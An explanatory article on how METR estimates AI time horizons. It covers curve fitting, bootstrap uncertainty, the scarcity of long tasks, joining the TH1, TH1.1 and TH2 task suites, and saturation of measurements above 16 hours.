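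Nguyen and Fithian scored the predictions in four ways. The Brier score is the squared error, so if a model gives an AI system an 80 percent chance on a task, the score is 0.04 if the system passes and 0.64 if it fails. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which in the same example is 0.22 for a pass and 1.61 for a failure. The other two scores test the horizons directly. At the 50 percent level, the penalty is 0.5 whenever a system fails a task shorter than its estimated horizon or passes a longer one. At the 80 percent level, the penalty is 0.8 for failing a task shorter than the estimated horizon and 0.2 for passing a longer one. They calculated each score with all tasks weighted equally, with all task families weighted equally, and with METR's compromise between the two, for a total of 12 metrics.

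Both models had better point estimates than the baseline on all 12. Model 1 differs from the baseline only in its curve, so its advantage must come from the bend. But the 12 results are far from independent, because they all use the same runs and the Brier score is a blend of threshold scores like the last two. For most individual AI systems, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the evidence accumulates only when the systems are pooled. The test held out task families but never AI systems, so it does not show that the same curve will apply to future systems.

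### Nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A half-hour task is therefore, on average, only slightly harder for AI than a two-minute one. This makes a jump in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes a much smaller advance than a jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

A hypothetical example shows how an uneven relationship between human time and difficulty affects horizons. Suppose each doubling of human time normally adds 1 unit of difficulty, but only 0.2 units between 2 and 32 minutes. If a 2-minute task has a difficulty of 1.0, a 32-minute task has a difficulty of 1.8 and a 64-minute task 2.8. Suppose also that four successive AI systems each gain 0.6 units of ability.

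| AI system | Ability | 50 percent horizon | Doublings since the last system |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1.0 | 2 minutes | – |
| E | 1.6 | 16 minutes | 3.0 |
| F | 2.2 | 42 minutes | 1.4 |
| G | 2.8 | 64 minutes | 0.6 |

Ability rises steadily, but the horizon grows quickly at first and then its growth appears to slow. With these numbers, extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes about 0.7 units of ability, and extending it another tenfold, to 5 hours, takes about 3.2.

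In the real data, horizons change most for AI systems from the GPT-4 era, whose baseline horizons are between 2 and 15 minutes (GPT-4's is about 4 minutes). Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95 percent intervals, and much of the improvement in the scores comes from these GPT-4-era systems. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the two curves nearly coincide, so the bend hardly affects METR's figures for recent models.

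The systems whose horizons shift are in the middle of a trend that starts in 2019, so they have little effect on its slope, but they are at the beginning of a trend that starts in 2023, where a shift changes the slope most. For example, a horizon that grows from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 35 months doubles 7.5 times, or once every 4.7 months. This is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that METR put at 12 hours in early 2026. If the first horizon were really 2 minutes, the doubling time would be 4.1 months, and if it were 8 minutes, 5.4 months. The slope of a line fitted to many models could change by more or less than this, depending on how many early horizons shift and in which direction. Nguyen and Fithian give no revised doubling time. Their fits don't use release dates, and they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

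The cause of the flat stretch is unclear. One possible cause is time people spend on things other than the task itself. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead could flatten the curve if it varies from task to task. An eight-minute task might contain two minutes of work or six, so its recorded length would be a poor guide to its difficulty. A fixed overhead would make the curve steeper. If everyone lost five minutes, tasks with 1 and 10 minutes of real work would be recorded as 6 and 15 minutes, and a tenfold difference in work would look like a 2.5-fold one.

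The make-up of METR's suite may also contribute to the flat stretch. SWAA tasks last up to 30 seconds and most HCAST tasks last more than 4 minutes, so the suite has few tasks in between to measure how difficulty rises. Other tasks of 2 to 30 minutes might give a different curve. Testing whether the flat stretch holds for software work in general would require new tasks.

### A chart of ability, labelled in minutes

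Models 1 and 2 give each AI system a horizon and an ability, which Nguyen and Fithian call a Rasch ability. When they shifted and stretched Model 2's abilities to fit METR's log horizons as closely as possible, the two sets of numbers almost coincided, with an R² of 0.996. If log horizons had a standard deviation of four doublings, the typical discrepancy would be a quarter of a doubling, or about 19 percent. Model 2's own horizons were further from METR's than its rescaled abilities were.

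The straight-line method calculates a system's log horizon as α/β, which is its ability in different units. Model 2 also estimates ability, but then uses the curve to find the human time that corresponds to it. Leaving out that step gives almost exactly METR's numbers because a straight line is accurate enough to estimate ability well. A system's ability depends on its results on every task, and the flat stretch covers only part of the range. With a more strongly bent curve, the numbers would not have matched.

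METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of ability than of task length. If so, a straight trend means that ability has risen steadily, whatever the exact relationship between difficulty and human time. Equal steps on the chart are then roughly equal gains in ability, which would not be true if the horizons were corrected for the bend in that relationship. Calculating a doubling time, however, requires a conversion rate between ability and minutes. METR's method in effect applies one average rate to the whole suite, although the fitted curve implies a very different rate between 2 and 30 minutes.

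Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the bend is real, these numbers should not be called time horizons, though they may still be a valuable measure of ability. The close match shows only that the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It can't confirm the level in minutes, because the rescaling used METR's horizons to set both its zero and its unit.

### Five questions about the measure

Construct validity is the question of whether a measure captures what people take it to measure. For time horizons, and for any other ability scale tied to an outside quantity, Nguyen and Fithian propose a checklist of five questions:

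1. Do the tasks represent real work, so that an AI that solves them is capable in the sense people care about?
2. Do one number for ability and one for difficulty describe the results well, or would a model with more numbers fit much better?
3. Does human time mean the same thing for every task, does it capture what is wanted, and do the measurements record it accurately?
4. Does human time predict how difficult tasks are for AI? (Predictiveness.)
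5. Is the relationship between human time and difficulty the same at all lengths, so that equal gains mean the same thing? (Comparability.)

They test only the last two and assume that the answers to the first three are favorable. The third is a large assumption. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on issues from one of METR's own code repositories, the simplest issue was to write comments in ten Python files. The repository's maintainers took less than five minutes, an outside contractor took 93 minutes, and the models never completed it in about 30 runs. The task was surprisingly hard for AI only when measured by the maintainers' time.

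Human time can fail to predict AI success even when the time horizon is growing quickly. Suppose an older system passes 50 percent of 4-minute tasks and 46 percent of 15-minute tasks, while a newer one passes 54 percent and 50 percent. The 50 percent horizon has nearly quadrupled, from 4 minutes to 15, but the success rate at each length has risen by only 4 percentage points.

Nguyen and Fithian plot every task's estimated difficulty against its human time. They compare the fitted curve with a line that has the slope expected if human time accounted for half of the variation in difficulty. Human time predicts difficulty well over the whole suite, but for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the curve is flatter than that line and human time predicts difficulty poorly.

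Comparability fails for the same reason, since the same multiple of the horizon represents a smaller gain inside the flat stretch than outside it. Nguyen and Fithian's second plot avoids horizons and shows each AI system's chance of success at seven fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. Under Model 2, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes run close together, while the others are well separated. On this plot, a system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success at every task length. The straight-line baseline spaces the lines by the same rule at every length, so the problem doesn't appear there.

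Human time can also be a weaker guide in other kinds of work. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday computer tasks, 44 percent of the tasks that were easy for people were hard for the agents.

The curve may not stay straight beyond METR's longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian think another flat or steep stretch is quite plausible there. In a flat stretch, horizons could rise sharply with little gain in ability, and in a steep one they could stall while ability kept rising. Leading models are now close to the end of the measured range, so a bend there would affect current estimates more than the one at 2 to 30 minutes does.

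### Predicting human time from AI results

If difficulty and human time are closely related, researchers should also be able to estimate how long a task takes people from which AI systems pass it. Liu and colleagues developed BRIDGE to do this without running a new study of human times for every benchmark. It converts difficulty to minutes using METR's original 170 tasks.

The fit also includes four other benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug-fixing tasks, and MLE-bench uses machine learning competitions, of which Liu and colleagues included 38. GDPval has tasks from 44 occupations, with another AI model grading the answers, and Cybench has security puzzles. Many systems had attempted only one or two of the five benchmarks, so only 51 percent of the possible results were available. Removing up to 70 percent of those results hardly changed the order of the tasks by difficulty (the rank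 correlation with the full data stayed at 0.94).

On Cybench, the predicted times were within a factor of two of the first human solvers' times for 92 percent of tasks. The correlation was weaker than this suggests, with an R² of 0.45, and the comparison excluded every puzzle that no model had solved. The predictions were still more accurate than those of two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which read the tasks and consistently overestimated the times. They were also more accurate than predictions based on plain success rates, which were far too short.

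On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE's predicted times rose with the annotators' time bands. This is a mixed result, because the annotators estimated times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, while METR's times come from people new to the task. On the four short fixes they tried, METR's baseliners took much longer on average than the annotators had expected. If those four are typical, then by METR's standard BRIDGE underestimates how long short fixes take. One possible reason is that public bug fixes are easier for AI systems than METR's mostly private tasks of the same length.

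To estimate the trend, Liu and colleagues took the most able model in each two-month window and converted its ability into minutes. The six-month doubling time is based on horizons at 50 percent success, which reached about two hours for the best models. At 80 percent success, the horizon was about 40 minutes. The paper gives the doubling time at this threshold as about six months in the text and about seven in a caption.

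This support for METR's trend is only partly independent, although Liu and colleagues describe it as independent. The minutes come from METR's tasks, and the argument for a straight-line conversion starts from METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. The line fits well, with an R² of 0.81, but a line can fit well overall even when part of the relationship is nearly flat. In the invented conversion above, with one task at each doubling from 2 seconds to 8.5 hours, a straight line would account for 97 percent of the variance even though difficulty barely rises between 2 and 32 minutes.

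The estimated doubling time also depends on which variable the fitted line predicts. Liu and colleagues fitted the line that best predicts log human time from difficulty. A time horizon depends on how hard tasks of a given length are, so estimating it requires the line that best predicts difficulty from log human time. The two lines would be identical only if the data fit a line perfectly. With an R² of 0.81, log human time rises 1/0.81, or 1.23, times as much per unit of difficulty on the second line as on the first. A unit would then correspond to tasks 2.7 times as long instead of 2.26 times, and the same gains in ability would give a doubling time of about five months instead of six.

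Horizon estimates for the newest models also depend on a small overlap between benchmarks. Only 14 of the AI systems had results on METR's tasks, and the latest of these was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Six of the 14 also had results on SWE-bench Verified, and those six connect METR's time scale in minutes to everything released later. With so few shared models, one scale could be moderately stretched relative to the other without anyone noticing. A 25 percent stretch, for example, would change a six-month doubling time to 4.8 or 7.5 months, depending on its direction, for the part of the trend that relies on the other benchmarks.

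## How much does the choice of tasks within one suite matter?

Two tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, so a model's horizon depends partly on which tasks METR happened to write. In March 2026, METR called this the most important source of uncertainty in its results, ahead of its choice of statistical method. TH1.1 has only about 230 tasks, spanning lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so whichever kind of task is common at a given length strongly affects the estimate.

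### Resampling the suite

METR can't write dozens of fresh suites to see how much its results would vary. It imitates this with a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data. TH1.1 has about 80 task families, with between one and 20 tasks each. One round works as follows:

1. Draw 80 families at random, returning each to the pool before the next draw. Some families come up two or three times, and about 37 percent never come up.
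2. Draw tasks in the same way within each chosen family.
3. Draw from the model's attempts at each chosen task.
4. Recalculate the task weights, fit the success curve and read off the horizon.

The published interval covers the middle 95 percent of the horizons from 10,000 rounds. Results within a family tend to be correlated, so drawing single tasks instead of whole families would make the interval too narrow.

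METR weights each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n, which suits families whose tasks are moderately correlated. For example, nine tasks with a correlation of 0.25 carry as much information as three independent ones, and their weights add up to three. METR found that the trend was not sensitive to the weighting.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, therefore shows how much its horizon could vary between suites of this kind. In 2.5 percent of the rounds, the sampled tasks were so hard for the model that its horizon fell below the lower figure. A lead author on the original paper, writing for METR, had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Chance differences between runs matter much less. When METR reran the same tasks on different evaluation software, the estimate moved only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes.

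### What three long tasks can do

METR's intervals often run from half the estimate to twice the estimate. A hypothetical model, J, shows why. J attempts 100 unrelated tasks and either always passes or always fails each one.

| Human time | Tasks | Passed by model J |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 30 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 30 | 25 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 13 |
| 4 hours | 10 | 4 |
| 16 hours | 10 | 1 |

The fitted curve gives model J a 50 percent horizon of just under 2 hours. Passing two more of the 16-hour tasks would raise the horizon to almost 3 hours, and passing three more would raise it to about 3 hours 40 minutes. Three tasks out of 100 would therefore nearly double the horizon, with no improvement on tasks of 4 hours or less. Three more passes on 15-minute tasks would raise it to only about 2 hours 10 minutes. Extra passes on long tasks raise the curve and also flatten it, which moves the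 50 percent point further out. Extra passes on short tasks make the curve steeper, which cancels most of the gain.

The standard formula for such a fit gives model J a 95 percent interval from about 1 hour to nearly 4 hours, a factor of two either way. TH1 had about as many tasks as this example, not counting the very short SWAA tasks. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so narrowing the interval to a factor of 1.4 either way would take about 400 unrelated tasks.

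Similarly, when METR left out the suite's 34 public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench problems.

For the strongest models, the upper end of the interval can be much more than twice the estimate. In some rounds, the sample contains few of the long tasks that these models fail, so there is little data to locate where the curve falls. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 in TH1 to 31 in TH1.1, the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times. Newer models soon became too capable for that suite as well, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

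### The shortage of tasks near the frontier

The leading horizon rose from about one hour to more than four in 2025. That December, the blog post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that TH1 had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, six of them between two and four hours. Passing one or two more of these tasks would lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Developers could bring this about, deliberately or not, by training on more problems of the same kind, since descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public.

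The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed about 60 percent of the tasks of one to two hours. Its horizon was still only 59 minutes, because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the author suspects that Anthropic had been cautious about training its models in hacking. If so, the short horizon partly reflected a weakness in one subject.

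Those 14 tasks are too few, and the horizon also depends on results from much longer tasks, which are scarce too. Model J's horizon nearly doubled because of tasks about eight times as long as the horizon. One of the original paper's authors replied to the post that the limited number and range of tasks was among the top reasons people read too much into time horizons. METR also advises against caring whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best, because the data can't reliably show such small differences.

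### Disturbing the data and splitting the suite

How much does all this affect the trend? In the March 2025 version of its paper, METR put the doubling time at 212 days, with a 95 percent interval of 171 to 249. It then tested how several sources of error would change the date at which AI reaches a horizon of one working month. For each source, it disturbed the data 10,000 times and recalculated the date:

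- **Tasks and runs:** METR resampled each of these.
- **Models:** METR resampled the models included in the trend.
- **Fitting choices:** METR switched the family weights on and off and varied a setting that affects how steep the curves are.
- **Human times:** METR multiplied every task's time by a random factor, based on how much baseliners' times vary.

Most of the uncertainty came from resampling the tasks and runs. With all the sources combined, the central estimate was late 2029, and the 80 percent interval was about two years wide. That interval covers only random errors from these sources. METR allowed for more uncertainty in its summary of the paper, where it was fairly confident of one to four doublings a year, or one every 3 to 12 months.

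METR also looked at parts of the suite separately.

| Tasks | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole suite | 2019–2025 | Horizon doubles every 212 days |
| HCAST and RE-Bench | 2023–2025 | Horizon doubles every 191 days |
| HCAST and RE-Bench | 2024 only | Horizon doubles about every three months |
| Less messy tasks under an hour | 2023–2025 | Success rate up 40 percentage points |
| Messier tasks under an hour | 2023–2025 | Success rate up 40 percentage points |

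The 191-day figure is close to the overall result but only weakly confirms it. When METR first measured this trend, it had only two models from 2023, and the horizons spanned just five doublings, so the error bars were very wide. METR wrote the SWAA tasks to fix this problem. It describes the trends on subsets split by source and length as similar but noisier, but its summary gives no further doubling times.

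METR uses "messiness" to mean features of real work that benchmarks usually leave out. Researchers scored each HCAST and RE-Bench task by how many of 16 such features it had, including limited resources, an unfamiliar situation and a need for real-time coordination. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points.

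Messiness therefore lowers the level of performance, but METR found no sign that it slows progress. However, equal gains in success rate don't guarantee equal doubling times. If success curves are equally steep, a rise from 50 to 90 percent (2.2 logits) would mean about a fifth more doublings of the time horizon than a rise from 20 to 60 percent (1.8 logits). The suite also has very few short tasks with high messiness scores, and none as messy as writing a research paper, so the result may not extend to such work.

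A small change to one task can affect people and AI in opposite ways. METR took a task of finding a fact in a folder of reports and gave the files meaningless names. The human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34 to 50 percent. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely.

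### When errors cancel and when they don't

If models find the same tasks easy, an unusually easy suite mostly moves the whole trend line up, since all models face the same tasks. METR found that models' results were still correlated, at 0.40 on average, after allowing for task length and each model's overall ability.

The errors in two horizons only partly cancel when the horizons are compared. If both horizons are equally uncertain, their ratio is less uncertain than either one only if the correlation between their errors is above 0.5. METR says the error bars for such comparisons are "a bit smaller", which suggests the correlation is not far above 0.5.

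The full trend also covers more doublings than the recent one, which makes its growth rate more certain. On TH1, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, with an interval of 162 to 223 days. For models since 2023, it estimated 165 days, with a wider interval of 129 to 211 days.

Errors don't cancel when they affect only some of the models. Suppose the three extra 16-hour tasks that model J passed were unusually easy for their length. An older model with a horizon of 4 minutes would probably still fail them, so only model J's horizon would be too long. If the two models came out 24 months apart, the apparent doubling time would fall from 5.0 to 4.2 months. If the trend instead started six years before model J, with a horizon of 2 seconds, the doubling time would fall only from 6.1 to 5.7 months. Something similar happened when METR enlarged its suite. GPT-4's estimated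 horizon went down and GPT-5's went up, so the growth between them looked faster.

The way METR chooses tasks could also distort the growth rate. METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. It tries to make them equally fair to people and AI, but acknowledges that some selection bias may remain.

The direction of this bias is hard to predict. Suppose the best current model can do half of all possible two-hour tasks. If the task writers leave out the ones it can do, it will fail nearly all the two-hour tasks in the suite, and its measured horizon will be far too short. The next generation of models, which wasn't used to select the tasks, will be less affected, so progress will look too fast. But if METR keeps adding tasks that each new best model fails, the newest models' horizons will be the most underestimated, and progress will look too slow. Task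 writers who guess at what AI will soon be able to do could also end up choosing long tasks that suit AI, which would make the strongest models' measured horizons too long.

The shortest tasks don't have this problem, because METR wrote all the SWAA tasks before seeing any AI attempts at them. METR therefore selected short and long tasks in different ways. Any resulting bias would vary with task length and so change the estimated doubling time. The bootstrap can't detect this bias, because every round draws from the tasks METR chose.

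## Can a new task suite be joined to an old one?

METR changed its task suite twice in 2026 because the best models were failing too few tasks. TH1.1 replaced TH1 in January, and TH2 followed in November with much longer tasks. Any trend from 2019 to late 2026 therefore joins results from different tests, and a bad join can make growth look faster or slower than it was. If a new suite changes every model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. If it shortens weak models' horizons and lengthens strong models' horizons, the estimated doubling time falls even though the models haven't changed.

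### What changed between TH1 and TH1.1

METR removed 15 of TH1's 170 tasks and added 73, which brought the total to 228. The additions were all HCAST tasks that METR had left out of the original study and that later passed its quality checks. METR also changed 53 of the tasks it kept. Of these, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time, and 13 both. METR usually changed or removed a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had an error, or there was an easy way to pass without doing the work.

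Only tasks that stay the same can link two tests. By these counts, 102 tasks, or 45 percent of the new suite, were unchanged. METR did not use them to calculate a conversion between the suites. It fitted new success curves and relied on human time, the unit both suites share, to keep the results comparable. They are comparable without a conversion only if an hour-long task in TH1.1 is on average as hard for AI as an hour-long task in TH1.

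METR re-estimated horizons for 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. Some of the rest were no longer available or were far from the frontier when released, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. METR's comparison gives the old and new horizons for seven models.

| Model | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
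| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Six of the seven new horizons lie inside the old 95 percent intervals. The exception is the later GPT-4, whose TH1 interval ran from 4 to 16 minutes.

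The geometric mean of the seven horizons is only 4 percent shorter on TH1.1 than on TH1. But their spread, measured as the standard deviation in doublings, is 1.27 times as large. METR's doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days on TH1 to 131 on TH1.1, and the wider spread alone would cut it to about 130. METR describes progress as 20 percent more rapid on the new suite. More exactly, the doubling time is 21 percent shorter, which means 26 percent more doublings per year.

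Nearly all of the stretch comes from the two versions of GPT-4. The other five models' horizons rose by 23 percent on average and spread out by only 6 percent, which is close to a pure shift. Both GPT-4 versions have horizons of a few minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian found that task length predicts difficulty poorly in that range, so a modest change in the tasks may change their horizons a lot. With only seven shared models, two of which drive the result, the size of the stretch is very uncertain.

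The 95 percent interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 129 to 211 days on TH1 and from 107 to 161 days on TH1.1. The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old interval. METR warns against being too reassured by this. The interval reflects how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, but two thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 come from TH1, some of them in altered form, so the result should have moved less.

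METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts that it is now estimating a slightly different quantity. If so, the doubling times of 165 and 131 days differ partly because they measure slightly different things. Some of the difference is still a correction, since METR also repaired faulty tasks. For models since 2024, the doubling time fell by a similar proportion, from 109 days to 89.

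### Why the long trend stayed at 196 days

To compare the suites over the whole period, METR built a hybrid trend from the TH1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the TH1.1 horizons of later models. Its doubling time was 196 days, within a day of the TH1 estimate.

That agreement is less impressive than it looks. The table gives doubling times between three of the models, calculated from only their horizons and release dates.

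| Period | TH1 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 (February 2019 to March 2023) | 6.7 months | 7.3 months |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 (March 2023 to November 2025) | 5.6 months | 4.9 months |
| GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 (whole period) | 6.2 months | 6.1 months |

Lowering GPT-4's horizon makes growth slower before 2023 and faster afterwards, and the two effects cancel over the whole period. GPT-4 hardly influences the fitted slope because it is near the middle of the timeline. The oldest models influence the slope a great deal, but their horizons are the same in both trends. The shape of the trend did change, and METR notes that the hybrid points follow a straight line slightly less closely.

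The hybrid shows that the long-run rate hardly depends on which of the two suites METR used for models since 2023. But it provides no new evidence about growth before then, and it assumes that the three oldest models would have had the same horizons on TH1.1.

For GPT-2 this is a reasonable assumption. Its two-second horizon comes from the SWAA tasks, and it would presumably have failed all the added HCAST tasks, as METR assumed it would the old ones. The assumption is less certain for GPT-3.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts that model's horizon at about 30 seconds, only a few doublings below GPT-4's. If GPT-3.5's horizon had also fallen 35 percent on the new suite, GPT-4's would be 3.4 doublings above it instead of 2.8. Growth would then appear to have sped up earlier than it does in the hybrid.

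### New tasks and new software together

At the same time, METR changed the software that runs the tests from Vivaria, which it had developed in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The two came with different scaffolds and prompts, which can change how well a model does on the same task. For three models, METR measured the horizon with every combination of task suite and software.

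| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

METR attributes most of the change in horizons to the tasks and to chance, and only a small share to the software. The results for o3 support this. With Inspect, switching to the new tasks raised its horizon by about half, while switching software on the new tasks left it almost the same. Changing either the tasks or the software alone lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9 minutes to about 6, and changing both lowered it to 5, so its fall has no single cause.

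METR also ran two stronger models on the old tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was a third longer with Inspect (164 minutes, compared with 122), while Opus 4.5's was 7 percent shorter. These figures include chance differences between runs, so METR also tested the underlying scores. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. Average scores were higher with Vivaria on 51 tasks and with Inspect on 31, but the difference was statistically significant for only three tasks.

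Growth looks faster if a change of software shortens an older model's horizon by a third and barely affects a newer one's. GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 came out 18 months apart. On the old tasks, their horizons are 5.0 doublings apart with Vivaria and 5.5 with Inspect, so switching from Vivaria to Inspect would by itself shorten the doubling time by about a tenth. Two models with such wide intervals can't establish an effect of that size, but it would be a sizable part of the total change of 21 percent, and METR's four-way comparison covers too few models to rule it out.

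The TH1.1 trend itself also mixes results from the old software and Inspect. METR ran o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software because OpenAI was about to retire both models. No one can now repeat those runs with Inspect, or run either model on a later suite to link it to TH1.1.

### The ceiling at 16 hours

TH1.1 was close to its limit almost from the start. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

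On an ordinary benchmark, saturation means the best scores bunch together near the maximum. On MMLU, Lee's example, leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024. A time horizon has no maximum, so the estimate keeps rising, but it becomes less precise because there are fewer and fewer failures to base it on.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the information runs out. Suppose a suite has 31 long tasks: 16 that take people 8 hours, 10 that take 16 hours and 5 that take 30 hours. Suppose also that a model's log-odds of success fall by 0.8 each time task length doubles, as model B's did.

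| True horizon | Expected passes out of 31 |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 12.0 |
| 16 hours | 17.7 |
| 32 hours | 22.8 |
| 64 hours | 26.5 |
| 128 hours | 28.8 |

Doubling from 8 to 16 hours adds almost six passes, while doubling from 64 to 128 hours adds about two. Even if all the tasks were unrelated, chance alone would typically move the 32-hour model's count by two or three passes. Above 16 hours, a full doubling is therefore hard to distinguish from luck.

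Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this point in February 2026. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the result from about 14 and a half hours, the figure Becker remembered, to 8 or 20. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, and the chart seemed to show progress speeding up. Lee concludes that no one could tell whether the speedup was real. Taken at face value, the bottom of the interval would mean no progress since GPT-5.2, and the top would mean more than three doublings in two months.

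The human times for the longest tasks are also uncertain, because most are estimates. METR had timed people successfully on only 5 of TH1.1's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in TH1. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) cites the scarcity of long tasks and the guessed times as reasons not to take the 12-hour estimate literally. Cotra, who works at METR, still treated the result as a sign of rapid progress. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, and the estimate reached 12 hours within weeks.

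On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, less than twice that limit. The suite could show that a model this strong had a long horizon, but could not reliably measure its length. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October that Mythos was the last point on the chart.

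METR continued testing models without estimating their time horizons. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not establish one. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed. METR judged these results, together with a small amount of evidence from Anthropic, consistent with an advance roughly on trend.

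The evaluation of Mythos 5.1 in September relied even more on the developer. METR (2026) worked primarily from Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and background information about earlier models, and added a few tests of its own. Such evidence can show that a new model is better than the last one, but it does not give a horizon in hours. Forecasters therefore went about six months without usable measurements for the part of the trend that mattered most to them.

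### TH2 and much longer tasks

Extending the suite is simple in principle but expensive. METR pays its baseliners at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, so estimating how long humans take on one such task would cost at least $32,000. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than money, because many skilled programmers would have to leave their jobs to spend weeks on a test.

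Kinniment and colleagues published the update with TH2 on November 20, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

The doubling time on TH2 is reportedly about 3.6 months. Whether that is faster than before depends on the years it covers. TH1.1 gave 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024, and TH1 had already given 3.6 months for models since 2024. Even compared with the 4.3 months, a stretch of only 19 percent would account for the difference. The change from TH1 to TH1.1 produced a larger stretch, although two thirds of the tasks carried over. A new suite can therefore move the doubling time from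 4.3 to 3.6 months without any change in the pace of progress.

Longer tasks are also harder to link to the old suite than the additions to TH1.1 were. Linking two suites requires models that pass some tasks and fail others in each suite. With model B's slope, a model with a five-hour horizon would pass a 40-hour task about 8 percent of the time, and a model with a one-hour horizon about 1 percent of the time. Most older models would fail the new tasks, which reveals little about how hard those tasks are. The useful models are the strongest recent ones, but TH1.1 measured their horizons least well.

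An analyst can avoid a separate link by fitting old and new tasks together, with human time as the common scale. The join then depends on the human times assigned to the longest tasks. If experts overestimate how long people would need for a month-long project, strong models get credit for longer tasks than they have done. Weak models fail those tasks anyway, so their horizons hardly change, and the estimated doubling time is too short.

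### Tasks that call for judgment

A task that takes weeks usually differs from a one-hour task in more than length. METR (2026) pointed out in January that all the tasks in its suite were self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. The meaning of a three-year horizon is also unclear. It could describe an AI that replaces a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or one that does the whole job alone. METR had no tasks with repeated human feedback, so it could not use its data to choose between these readings.

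The November update includes tasks that cannot be checked automatically. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The report, which follows an article in *MIT Technology Review*, connects these results with reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. It has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

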